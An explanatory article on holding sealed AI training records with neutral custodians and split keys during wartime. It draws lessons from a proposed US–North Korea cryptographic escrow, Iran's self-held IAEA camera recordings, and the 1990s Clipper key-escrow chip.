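# Wartime custody of sealed AI verification records by neutral holders and split keys

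## What are escrowed verification records, and why would an outsider hold them?

In escrow, one party leaves something of value with a third party, who may release it only on conditions that everyone agreed beforehand. House buyers use it for their deposits. To create escrowed verification records, a state or company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), the depositor, would encrypt a detailed record of what it had trained and leave it with outsiders, the custodians. These could be a neutral state, an international organisation, or several holders who each keep part of the key. The custodians would later open the record under the agreed release rule so that inspectors could check whether the depositor had kept to an agreement limiting AI development.

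The arrangement matters most in a war. Suppose two states have accepted a limit on how large a model they may train, and then start fighting each other. Neither will admit the other's inspectors, and each suspects the other of using the war as cover to break the limit. When peace talks begin, neither can show that it complied. Records that outsiders held throughout the war might settle the question. Nobody has yet set up such custody for AI, so most of the evidence on how it might work comes from arms control, cryptography, diplomacy and the safekeeping of other valuables.

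Outsiders need records because they cannot easily tell one AI training run from another. Satellite images can locate a data centre without showing what it computed. To train a modern model, developers run thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting an enormous set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model does well on its training data. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a dangerous model and a beneficial one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

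### What would go under seal

Shavit calls the central record a training transcript. It contains the metadata needed to repeat the run (settings, random seed, and the measure of error that the training reduces), the training data in the exact order the model received it, and snapshots of the weights saved at intervals during training. Inspectors would also need the training code.

The snapshots let an inspector check a run without repeating all of it. She picks two neighbouring snapshots, $W_i$ and $W_{i+k}$, which are $k$ training steps apart. Starting from the earlier one, she reruns those steps on the recorded data to get her own version of the later one, $W'_{i+k}$. Because chips introduce small random differences, she accepts the segment if the distance $\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert$ is below a small tolerance. After enough segments have passed, she can use the transcript to work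 out how much computing the run used, what kind of data went in, and how the finished model scores on agreed tests. If the order of the data or every second snapshot is missing, the check becomes far harder or impossible, so a summary of the run would be a poor substitute for the full transcript.

A genuine transcript of a permitted run does not show whether the depositor also carried out a forbidden one. To check that, inspectors need logs of what all the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting, in which inspectors add up the chip time that verified work explains, subtract it from the total available, and see whether enough remains for a violation. The accounting is imprecise because chips often recompute intermediate results to save memory. A run that a developer declares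 at 10^25 operations may actually have used 1.5 × 10^25, and a cheat could try to hide other work in that gap.

A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB) per snapshot, so 200 snapshots take up 400 TB. This leaves out the training data and logs. It also leaves out the optimiser's state, a set of running averages that Shavit says a snapshot should include with common training methods, and which could triple the total if stored at the same precision. Storage is still cheap next to training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) quotes $90 for a 2 TB solid-state drive, so the drives for one 400 TB copy would cost about $18,000. A state could afford to leave copies in several countries, though it might not be willing to.

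### Sealing the records and fixing their contents

Encryption keeps the records secret by turning them into ciphertext, which nobody can read without the key. A typical modern key is only 32 bytes long. The depositor can therefore give 400 TB of encrypted records to a custodian it would never trust with the contents, as long as it gives the key to a different custodian or splits it among several others.

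A depositor needs more than encryption to prove that the records opened after the war are the ones it deposited. It must also publish a commitment at the start, a short value that fixes a record's content without revealing it. The most detailed design for using commitments in a treaty comes from nuclear disarmament. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) addresses a deadlock between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites and weapons. North Korea had good reason to refuse, because the declaration would also serve as a target list if the talks collapsed.

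Their building block is the hash function, a procedure that turns a message of any length into a short string, typically 256 or 512 bits. The same message always gives the same hash, and a tiny change in the message gives a very different one. Nobody can feasibly recover the message from its hash, or find two messages that share a hash, which is called a collision. For a 256-bit hash, brute force would take about 2^256 attempts to recover a message and about 2^128 to find a collision. Publishing a hash therefore commits the publisher to one message. Researchers have found collisions in older hash functions, including two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, which was once a standard. Philippe and his co-authors suggest combining several functions, so that the result stays collision-free as long as one of them does. Each side could then nominate a function it trusts.

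An adversary could easily work out a short declaration from its bare hash by guessing the text, hashing the guess and comparing the two hashes. The declaring state therefore mixes in a secret random number before hashing. It also mixes in a random number that the other side supplies on the day, which proves that it did not prepare the commitment earlier.

The design uses a Merkle tree so that North Korea can reveal one item of its declaration at a time. With a single hash of the whole declaration, it would have to reveal everything or nothing. Each item of information is a leaf of the tree. The state hashes the leaves, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value is left, the root, which is all it publishes. To open one leaf later, it reveals the text of that leaf and the neighbouring hash at each level on the way up. Anyone can then redo the hashing and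 check whether the result matches the published root. The neighbouring hashes reveal nothing about the other leaves.

For North Korea, each leaf represents a point on a map. Philippe and his colleagues lay a grid between 37.5° and 43.5° north and 124° and 131° east, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude, for a total of 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points. A point's two grid coordinates, written in binary and joined, form an 18-bit string that gives the left and right turns from the root to its leaf. Opening that leaf takes 18 neighbouring hashes, or 576 bytes with a 256-bit function. Only about 100 to 200 leaves would describe real sites. The rest hold commitments to "nothing here", which outsiders can't tell apart from the others.

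North Korea could then reveal one site at a time as negotiations progressed, and each successful inspection would raise confidence in the parts of the declaration still sealed. In each leaf, a first message gives the site's type, position and status, along with the hash of a second message. The second message lists warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium, and can stay sealed until shortly before inspectors arrive. If the United States suspects activity somewhere, it can name the coordinates and ask North Korea to prove whether the declaration includes that place. A missing site would trigger a special inspection, so omitting one is risky.

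The scheme carries over to AI almost unchanged. Each weight snapshot, block of training data and day of compute logs becomes a leaf. Inspectors could open snapshots 57 and 58 and the data between them while the other 198 snapshots stay sealed. Philippe and his co-authors also describe a version for repeated declarations, in which the state signs each new commitment together with a hash of the previous one. A belligerent could publish a 32-byte commitment every week of a war and could not then alter its earlier records without breaking the chain.

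### What a commitment leaves undone

Despite its name, the North Korean escrow has no third party. The declaring state keeps all the records, including the declaration and the random numbers, and gives the outside world a single root hash. If the state alters a record, the hashes will no longer match. But the mathematics can't force the state to open a record, and nothing stops it from destroying them all.

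North Korea's negotiating partners could accept this because the sites would still be there. Inspectors can visit a storage bunker, and satellites can watch the roads around it. A finished training run leaves much less evidence, since the chips are reassigned to other work and the finished weights fit on a drive or two. Under Shavit's scheme, each chip's built-in software would save a copy of its share of the weights at random moments and log a hash, either in the chip's own protected memory or on a server that the inspectors trust. But the copy goes into storage that the developer controls. If the developer wipes that storage, the inspectors still have the hash but no weights to check against it.

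Custody is meant to fill this gap. An outsider who holds the ciphertext prevents the depositor from destroying the only copy. But a depositor who alone has the key can still keep the records unreadable by withholding it, so outsiders must also hold the key, or enough pieces to rebuild it. The commitment remains useful because it protects the depositor from a custodian who tampers with the files, and the custodian from a depositor who later calls them forgeries.

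Other evidence would survive a war too. Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six main ways of verifying an AI agreement, and these need little new technology. But these sources are better at revealing a forbidden run than at establishing that none took place, which is what a state that kept its promises needs to show.

### Why war makes the problem harder

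Peacetime verification depends on regular access. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to make about 770 chip inspections a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations by an owner of 100,000 chips. They look for violations from the past few months, and the developer has to store its training transcripts only until they come. In a war the visits stop, and years may pass between training and inspection while the developer keeps sole control of the evidence.

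Peacetime schemes also rely on a presumption of guilt. Shavit compares them to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is a bad sign. If a large number of chips were destroyed, he would want the inspecting side to investigate whether the owner was lying, but he calls this scenario rare. In a war, such destruction is routine. A state that has broken the agreement can blame a missile strike for the loss of its records, and sometimes such a claim will be true.

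Current proposals make such losses more likely, partly by design. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose gathering AI chips into declared facilities, and count it as an advantage that consolidated chips are easier to monitor and to strike. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues outline a similar arrangement, in which AI development stays in large data centres at known locations, so that a state that starts to leave the agreement puts those data centres at risk. This may well discourage cheating, but any records kept on site would be in the buildings an enemy has most reason to bomb.

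The contents of the records are valuable in their own right. Scher and Thiergart warn that in some futures where states need verification, code and weights will be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. An enemy who decrypted a snapshot could run the model, copy it or search it for weaknesses. Depositors therefore have a legitimate reason to keep the records from everyone, which a dishonest depositor can also use as an excuse.

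If the records vanish, a state that kept the agreement loses its best proof of compliance, while a state that broke it is better off. Once the war begins, each government knows whether it complied, and one that cheated will object to every custodian. The parties would therefore have to agree on custody before the fighting, while each still fears the other's cheating more than its own exposure. Even then, a government at war may balk at depositing the weights of a model it is using in battle, however good the encryption.

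### Four ways custody can fail

*Premature opening* is any reading of the records before the release rule allows it. It does immediate damage that nobody can undo. A custodian might sell the key, a belligerent might steal it, or a government might pressure enough key holders to rebuild it.

*Permanent loss* means that the records can never be opened, because the ciphertext or too much of the key is gone. The cause may be a bomb, a decayed drive or a key holder who died without a successor. The loss may benefit the depositor.

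A *false deposit* is a record that was already wrong when the depositor sealed it, either because the transcript was forged or because it was genuine but left out the run that mattered. Better custodians can't prevent this, since they keep whatever they receive, and a commitment binds the depositor to a false record just as it would to a true one. The safeguards have to apply when the record is made. Shavit would have the chips log hashes of the model's weights at random times and have the developer commit to its data and settings before a run begins, when it cannot yet know which weights will be logged. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a separate processor, in a tamper-proof case beside the AI chip, that produces its own records of the training. These methods are unfinished. Researchers have already found ways to fool the early checks that re-run training, and Shavit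 leaves a provably secure version as an open problem.

*Blocked opening* happens when the records are intact and genuine and the agreed conditions for opening them have been met, but someone whose consent or key share is required refuses to provide it. That could be a defeated government or a custodian that has since joined an alliance.

Guarding against one failure can make another more likely. Letting more people open the records makes loss and blocking less likely but premature opening easier. Requiring everyone's consent has the opposite effect.

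### Who stores the records in current AI proposals

Usually the inspected party does. Baker and colleagues give the question an appendix of its own, "Storing Sensitive Data for Verification", which is about storage by the party that is demonstrating its compliance. Their worry is leaks, since the stored data might include medical files or classified intelligence. They offer five options, which negotiators could combine:

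- exempt owners of small amounts of data from the storage requirement;
- let the owners of the data keep their own logs and submit them on request;
- keep the data only briefly, perhaps for days, especially if inspectors find no discrepancies;
- encrypt the data in a physically secure data centre, or keep it in the owner's own jurisdiction, or both;
- store only a small random sample, which the inspecting side could pick blindly from a list of hashes.

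They estimate that storing data from a model's everyday use costs around 0.01 per cent as much as running the model. Their safeguards against premature opening are sensible in peacetime, but two of them would be counterproductive in a war. Records that the owner deletes after a few days cannot clear anyone three years later, and local storage leaves the evidence with the party under suspicion.

Scher and Thiergart would likewise have data centre operators keep a registry of training transcripts. They want the registry encrypted except when it is used in a data centre that both sides trust. They rate it as highly feasible in less than a year, so record-keeping is probably not the obstacle to wartime custody.

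The draft superintelligence agreement comes closest to providing for an outside holder. It would cover training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, with American and Chinese inspectors on site. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, but the state must give an international technical body copies of the model, including the finished version, on request. That body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China and may not withhold anything from them, which on a plain reading includes the weights. If the two countries went to war, each would already have whatever the other had submitted. The body could therefore support joint supervision in peacetime, but it could not act as a custodian between its two leading members.

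Harack and colleagues want a data centre that both sides have verified, possibly on neutral ground, to run checks that reveal only their results. This centre would test records rather than store them, though one building might do both. They note that a party leaving an agreement might seize whatever resources lie within its borders. An archive could be seized in the same way. For military computing, they tentatively suggest sealing chips inside shipping containers that report continuously from secret locations, with compulsory reinspection of any container that stops reporting. In a war, containers would often stop reporting, and the other side could hardly demand to look inside.

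Work from 2026 has done little to fill this gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements, sorts the measures that keep a monitored facility within the rules into five groups: verifying chip activity, auditing declared training runs, controls built into hardware, prior authorisation, and preparatory infrastructure. Safekeeping of the records is not among them, although an audit after the fact requires that somebody kept them. The abstract of *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches and mentions neither storage nor war.

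These proposals barely address wartime custody. They don't specify who would hold the records after inspectors leave, or what rule would govern opening them after a peace. They were designed for states that are still talking to each other. If negotiators adopted the usual peacetime arrangement, each belligerent would hold the sealed evidence about itself during the war, much as Iran held the recordings from nuclear inspectors' cameras.

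## What happens when the inspected state keeps its own sealed records?

In the simplest arrangement, the inspected state keeps the records itself, under the inspectors' seals, and promises to hand them over when certain conditions are met. The closest real case began in February 2021, when Iran started keeping the recordings from cameras owned by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes worldwide.

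### The arrangement of February 2021

In the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal also let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its own commitments step by step. On 15 February 2021, it told the IAEA that a new Iranian law required it to end the deal's extra transparency measures on 23 February.

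Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, flew to Tehran and reached a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" on 21 February. He described it to his board in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one of a series of reports with that title. The agency's equipment would run for up to three more months, and Iran would keep the data. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, the two sides did not publish the annex containing the details. The IAEA later said it would get the data "if and when Iran resumes implementation of its nuclear-related commitments under the JCPOA". The aim was to restore what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken account of what a state has made and where it is.

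The terms soon became unclear. On 24 May the two sides agreed to a one-month extension. Four days later Iran wrote that the understanding had expired and that it had decided not to extend it, though it would not erase the data for up to a month. When that month ran out, Iran had not replied to Grossi's letter asking what would happen next, and the agency had only informal indications that the cameras were still running. Because the cameras did not regularly transmit data to Vienna, inspectors had to service them and change the storage media every three months, and by late August this work was overdue.

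On 12 September 2021 Iran agreed to let inspectors replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under the seals of both the IAEA and Iran's atomic energy organisation. Such a seal shows whether someone has opened a container, if an inspector can return to check it. It does not stop anyone from opening or removing the container.

### The missing recording from Karaj

By then some of the data was already missing. On 23 June 2021 an apparent sabotage attack hit a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, that made centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows. Iran blamed Israel for the attack. It removed the workshop's four IAEA cameras and did not answer two requests to examine them until 30 August.

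Inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September, 73 days after the attack. The IAEA reported that week that they had found one camera destroyed, one severely damaged and two apparently intact. They recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed the media without examining them, so they could not tell whether the data was readable. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit "were not present among the remnants". The agency asked Iran to find them and explain their absence.

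In December an unnamed Iranian official said that the sabotage had also destroyed the storage device, according to Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*. When Grossi was asked on 17 December whether the device could have vanished in the attack, he replied, "We have doubts about that" (Khera, 2021, *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data*). Crisis Group, an organisation that monitors conflicts, quotes him as calling the disappearance "very strange".

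Iran's account could be true, since a blast that wrecks a camera may well wreck its memory. But Iran had sole control of the wreckage for ten weeks. If inspectors had reached the workshop in June, they could have searched the debris for fragments of the recorder, but by September they could only examine what Iran had brought them.

Meanwhile nobody was monitoring the Karaj workshop. In late September inspectors serviced the equipment everywhere else, but Iran turned them away from Karaj. Its envoy to the agency, Kazem Gharibabadi, argued that the workshop was still under investigation and that the September agreement did not cover it. In a post reproduced by EA WorldView (2021), he wrote that Iran's decisions on monitoring equipment were "only based on political rather than legal considerations". Davenport (2021) recounts in *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* that the agency tried twice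 more in October and failed. She also cites a Wall Street Journal report in which officials said the workshop had made parts for about 170 centrifuges since August, though the newspaper found no evidence that Iran was diverting any to secret use.

On 15 December Iran agreed to replacement cameras at Karaj, and the IAEA installed them later that month. The agreement did not deal with the missing recording. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), another Washington research group, dates the gap in knowledge from June 2021 to January 2022 and doubts that the IAEA can establish whether Iran diverted components during that time.

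### The end of the recordings

In April 2022 Iran moved the Karaj machines to its site at Natanz and let the agency install cameras there, but it still refused to release any recordings. Its envoy said that the memory cards would "not be provided to the Agency until Iran resumes implementation of JCPOA", according to Crisis Group. The refusal affected current monitoring as well as the historical record, because without the recordings the agency could not confirm whether a new workshop at Isfahan had started production.

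The recording stopped two months later. On 8 June the IAEA's board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites, as Gambrell (2022) reported in *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*. The same day, Iran told the agency that the extra monitoring equipment would have to be removed. Between 9 and 11 June inspectors took out 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy water plant. They stored the equipment on site under IAEA seals.

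In its report of 9 June 2022, the agency accepted that the loss at Karaj ruled out full continuity of knowledge about rotor and bellows production, but it could still compare the surviving footage with whatever Iran later declared. This required the seals to stay intact and the cameras to be back within three to four weeks, and the cameras were not back in time.

By November 2022 the recordings were still under seal in Iran, and the IAEA described a much harder task. It would have to confirm their "integrity, comprehensiveness and accuracy" by comparing them with Iran's declarations. Iran would have to provide all its related records, and inspectors would need additional powers to check them. Even then, the months without cameras would leave "considerable challenges".

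Indirect evidence suggests that the IAEA never got to use the recordings. Iran did not resume its commitments, so the condition for release was never met. In September 2025 the agency still gave February 2021 as the date it had last verified centrifuge manufacturing. Usable recordings should have moved that date forward by more than a year. The agency had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, "which it will not be possible to restore". It blamed the loss on the removal of its equipment in 2022.

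Israel began striking Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. The IAEA concluded from satellite images that the attacks had destroyed two buildings at Karaj and hit a building at the Tehran Research Center and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan. Inspectors had sealed cameras and recordings at the Tehran centre and at workshops in Isfahan three years earlier. If the recordings were still there, the strikes may have destroyed them, but the agency could not check. It withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

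An agreement signed in Cairo that September allowed some inspections to restart at undamaged facilities, until Iran terminated it in November. In February 2026 Iran called normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, the IAEA wrote that it "cannot provide any information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges". It still had not gained access to the workshops.

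The agency knew far more about what its inspectors had seen for themselves. Under a separate safeguards agreement, they had kept visiting the enrichment plants until days before the 2025 attacks. The agency could therefore estimate that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium just before the war. It also knew that the plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges, but not how many others Iran had built.

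### Why the arrangement failed

The attack on Karaj gave Iran an explanation for the missing data that nobody could test, partly because Iran alone controlled the site and partly because there was no second copy. If the camera had sent encrypted footage abroad each day, it would have mattered much less whether the explosion destroyed the recorder. AI records are easy to copy, so a state that keeps its only set in a data centre chooses to run this risk.

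The release condition was just as damaging. The IAEA could do nothing to bring about the recordings' release, which depended on governments reviving a deal. The condition made some sense, since the recordings were meant to help restart the deal, but it also meant that the agency would go without them if relations broke down and suspicion grew. Iran could meanwhile use the monitoring as leverage, and it ordered the cameras out on the day the agency's board censured it. AI records that a state must open only after a final peace settlement would have the same weakness.

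Gaps made the surviving recordings less useful. A recording of a workshop in March is of limited use if nobody knows what the workshop made between June and December. The same applies to a data centre's computing logs, since an entire training run could go unrecorded during a gap as long as the one at Karaj.

The IAEA had more reason to trust its cameras' recordings than AI inspectors would have to trust a developer's records, because it owned the cameras. An AI developer's logs and snapshots would come from the developer's own machines unless inspectors had installed trusted hardware beforehand, so the records might already be false when they were sealed.

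### The case for self-custody

For more than 15 months, self-custody kept cameras running that Iran would otherwise have switched off. The IAEA had no offer of a neutral archive. Grossi had only days to find an arrangement compatible with Iranian law, and a recording he might see later was better than none. If negotiators had revived the nuclear deal in the spring of 2022, most of the footage would have been available, though still with the gap at Karaj, and people might now remember the arrangement as a modest success.

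A government may be even less willing to part with AI records, because a snapshot of a model's weights reveals far more than footage of a workshop. A state that keeps its snapshots at home need not worry that a custodian will sell them or that someone will eventually break the encryption. If a state will accept only self-custody, the realistic alternative is to have no agreed records at all. Iran also suspected that the agency's cameras had helped the saboteurs. Grossi rejected the charge, but a government that believes such a thing is unlikely to send its records abroad.

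Supporters can also argue that refusing to open the records is evidence of cheating. How strong that evidence is depends on how often an honest state would refuse. Suppose inspectors initially think a state is equally likely to have cheated or complied, and they expect a cheating state to refuse 90 per cent of the time and an honest state 30 per cent. A refusal then raises the probability of cheating from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. But if political reasons would lead an honest state to refuse 80 per cent of the time, a refusal would raise the probability to only 53 per cent.

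These figures are invented, but Iran's case was closer to the second. Iran had made clear it would withhold all the recordings until the deal returned, so withholding them revealed little about what had happened at Karaj. The gap still caused suspicion. Davenport warned that if the agency could not reconstruct the workshop's history, speculation about secret work could undermine efforts to restore the deal.

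Negotiators could make a refusal more telling by fixing a date for opening the records, whatever the state of relations. They could also have the depositor send encrypted copies abroad, so that it could no longer blame missing files on an explosion. But a depositor that held the only key could still claim to have lost it.

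## What did the Clipper chip show about keys held in trust?

A depositor who gives the key to someone else can't later claim to have lost it. In the 1990s the US government built a system in which designated holders kept encryption keys, and both its supporters and its critics described it in detail.

On 16 April 1993 the US government announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls strongly while officials kept a copy of every chip's key. Police with a wiretap order could obtain the key and listen. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had designed the system. In February 1994 the government adopted it as a voluntary federal standard, the Escrowed Encryption Standard.

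### How the chip worked

*Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes the scheme. Smid managed it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Denning was one of the outside experts who reviewed it. Each chip carried a 32-bit serial number, its own 80-bit unit key and an 80-bit family key that all the chips shared.

For each call, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit session key to encrypt the call. The sending chip then prepared a copy of the session key for the police. It encrypted the session key with its unit key, added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum (a short number that lets the receiver detect tampering), and encrypted the whole package with the family key. The chip sent the resulting 128-bit package, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, at the start of the call. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a field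 that passed the check.

Anyone with the family key and a chip's unit key could read every call that chip encrypted, so the government split each unit key into two components. It used the exclusive-or, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. To split the four-bit key 1011, for example, a computer picks a random four-bit string, say 0110, as the first component. The second component is the exclusive-or of the key and the first component, which is 1101. Combining 0110 and 1101 in the same way gives back 1011.

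A thief who steals only 1101 learns nothing about the key. The key is 0000 if the other component is 1101, and 1111 if it is 0010. Each of the 16 possible keys matches exactly one value of the missing component, and because the computer picked that value at random, all 16 keys remain equally likely. With a real unit key, the thief would face 2^80 possibilities, or about 1.2 × 10^24. If the government had instead cut the key in half, a thief with one half would have had only 2^40 keys to try, about 1.1 trillion, as few as with the weak 40-bit encryption that American companies could already export.

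If a fire destroys every copy of 0110, the honest holder of 1101 cannot recover the key, for the same reason that a thief with only 1101 could not. Splitting a key therefore makes a leak less likely but a loss more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that over a long war each of two holders has a 5 per cent chance of leaking its component and a 5 per cent chance of losing it, independently of the other. The chance that both components leak is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single holder of the whole key. The chance that at least one component is lost is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent, nearly twice the single holder's risk.

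### Safes, couriers and certificates

NIST and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division were the escrow agents, and each held one of the two components of each key. Staff programmed the chips in a high-security room, at up to about 120 an hour. Each agent had to have an officer present, and if either officer stepped out, everybody had to leave and lock the room. Both agents supplied random numbers used to make the keys.

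Before writing the components to floppy disks, the computer encrypted them with a further key derived from two numbers, one supplied by each agent, so neither agent could read even its own component without the other's help. To guard against loss, the computer made four identical disks of each component. Two officers from each agent carried two disks each back to their offices in numbered, tamper-evident packages. They inspected each other's packages on arrival, then put two disks in a main safe and two in a backup safe, each of which took two people to open.

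When police came across an encrypted call on a lawful wiretap, they ran it through a Decrypt Processor, a PC with a special circuit board, which used the family key to read the chip's serial number. They then sent both agents a certificate that identified the investigators, the legal authority for the wiretap, its duration, the chip and the Decrypt Processor. A government attorney had to confirm that the wiretap was lawful.

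Two officers from each agent would then carry its component to the listening post, check the machine's serial number against the certificate and load their disks. The processor rebuilt the unit key internally, so nobody saw it. The police had to erase the key by the time the wiretap order expired and confirm to the agents that they had done so. If the agents received no confirmation, they had to alert the Justice Department.

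Custodians of AI records could copy most of these procedures, and a state could easily afford them. In its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), NIST estimated that the system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. It is much harder to tell how well the procedures would have kept a secret. Denning and Smid list the safeguards without assessing the remaining risk, and the agents had not yet released any operational keys when Denning and Smid wrote.

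### An access field that opened nothing

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way around the scheme without attacking the safes, the agents or the cipher. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA had given him samples of a plug-in computer card containing a more advanced version of the chip. He used them to learn how the hardware forced users to send the access field.

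Blaze (1994) explains in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that the weak point was the checksum. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the access field contained the right session key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which a random 128-bit string would pass about once in 65,536 (2^16) attempts. An attacker did not need to know how the chip calculated the checksum, because he could test candidates on his own card. At 38 milliseconds per test, a search would take about 42 minutes on average, or under 45 seconds with sixty cards working in parallel.

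The other party's chip would accept the forged field and decrypt the message as usual. Police who intercepted the message would find a random serial number, and a random string in place of the encrypted session key. The escrow agents could follow every procedure and still have nothing useful to give the police. Evasion was even easier if both people wanted it, because the receiver's card could generate an access field and load it back into itself, so the sender never had to transmit one.

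The finding made the front page of the New York Times, and NIST replied on 2 June 1994 with its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. NIST pointed out that the attack exposed nobody's messages and was too slow for telephone calls, and that anyone determined to avoid a wiretap could more easily use a different encryption product. It also said that the government's researchers had known users could disable the access feature with enough effort, and had accepted this.

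A technical fact sheet, which Ferguson (1994) reposted as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, explains why the checksum was so short. Industry first opposed any checksum, then agreed to one if the access field stayed within 128 bits. The encrypted session key took up 80 of those bits and the serial number 32, which left 16 for the checksum. The designers had lengthened the serial number from 25 bits so that several manufacturers could make the chips.

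For telephones, this was a reasonable defence. Denning and Smid add that AT&T's telephone device had no external connection for testing fields and would time out if it did not receive a valid one quickly. They also expected production cards to lock up after too many faulty fields. But Blaze had built a working version of his attack for encrypted file storage, where the search could run in the background with a delay the user would barely notice. AI records are stored files too. Frankel and Yung later attacked both Clipper and several rival designs in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

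Depositors and custodians can avoid Clipper's mistake by checking files and keys against a 256-bit hash instead of a 16-bit checksum. But a matching hash would not show that the key opened a genuine record, so a custodian might hold worthless material throughout a war unless inspectors had tested it beforehand.

Clipper also shows the risk of relying on tamper-resistant chips to produce the records. NIST cited estimates that the chip's casing would resist specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million for one to four years. A belligerent could spend far more on breaking into the chips in its own data centres, and the war might last longer than four years.

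### Two agents under one government

Before adopting the standard, NIST received comments from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, nearly all of them opposed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, collected and forwarded 225 of the 298, so the total is better evidence of organised opposition than of public opinion. Ten of the organisations and 199 of the individuals worried about individual rights, and some argued that the government could not be an independent escrow agent. NIST replied that the choice of agents was separate from the technical standard and was up to the attorney general.

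The critics were right that the agents were not independent. NIST belonged to the Commerce Department and the other agent to the Treasury, and both departments answered to the president. So did the FBI, which would be the first agency to use the keys. Splitting the keys protected people from a burglar or a corrupt official at one agency, but not from a superior who could give orders to both.

The release rules had the same weakness. Froomkin (1996) points out in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a legal analysis of the scheme, that no statute backed them. The executive branch had issued the rules itself and could change them at any time, perhaps without telling the public. The attorney general had also stated that they gave no legal rights to people under surveillance. Someone whose key leaked could sue whoever had tapped the line illegally, but apparently not the escrow agents, even for negligence.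 Froomkin calls "escrow" a misnomer because the arrangement served the police rather than the callers.

The administration considered other escrow agents. NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee in June that a working group was looking at organisations outside the Cabinet departments, and later versions of the policy would have let private companies hold the keys.

Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals objected that the cipher, Skipjack, was secret. The government had classified it so that nobody could build a version without the access field. Denning and other outside experts examined it and found no significant risk that anyone could break it, but the public could not check their finding. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. AI records do not need a secret cipher, because a published one would work.

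One industry organisation also warned that anyone who obtained a chip's unit key could decrypt everything the chip had ever encrypted or would encrypt in future, although better engineering could have prevented this. NIST replied that later chips might include such protection. A depositor of AI records could easily avoid the problem by encrypting each snapshot and each week of logs under a separate key, so that releasing one key would not expose the rest.

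### Why the scheme failed

Clipper failed quickly as a product. AT&T was the only company to release a full product based on it, a telephone attachment that cost over $1,000, and by 1996 Froomkin described Clipper as a curiosity. The more advanced chip did better because the Defense Department chose it for a messaging system with a projected two million users.

The wider policy outlasted the Clipper chip. In July 1996 the administration announced a version called "key recovery", in which trusted private companies would hold the keys. That October it offered to let companies export encryption with 56-bit keys for two years if they committed to building key-recovery products. By the end of the decade it had given up on the policy and relaxed the export rules.

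For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people who had been involved, including former NSA officials, lobbyists and privacy campaigners, to find out why the policy failed. They conclude that industry resistance mattered most. Microsoft and its allies argued that foreign customers would refuse to buy products whose keys Washington held. Those customers had alternatives, since a software trade association had already counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones in 1993. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired President Clinton's interagency committee on encryption, called industry the biggest factor.

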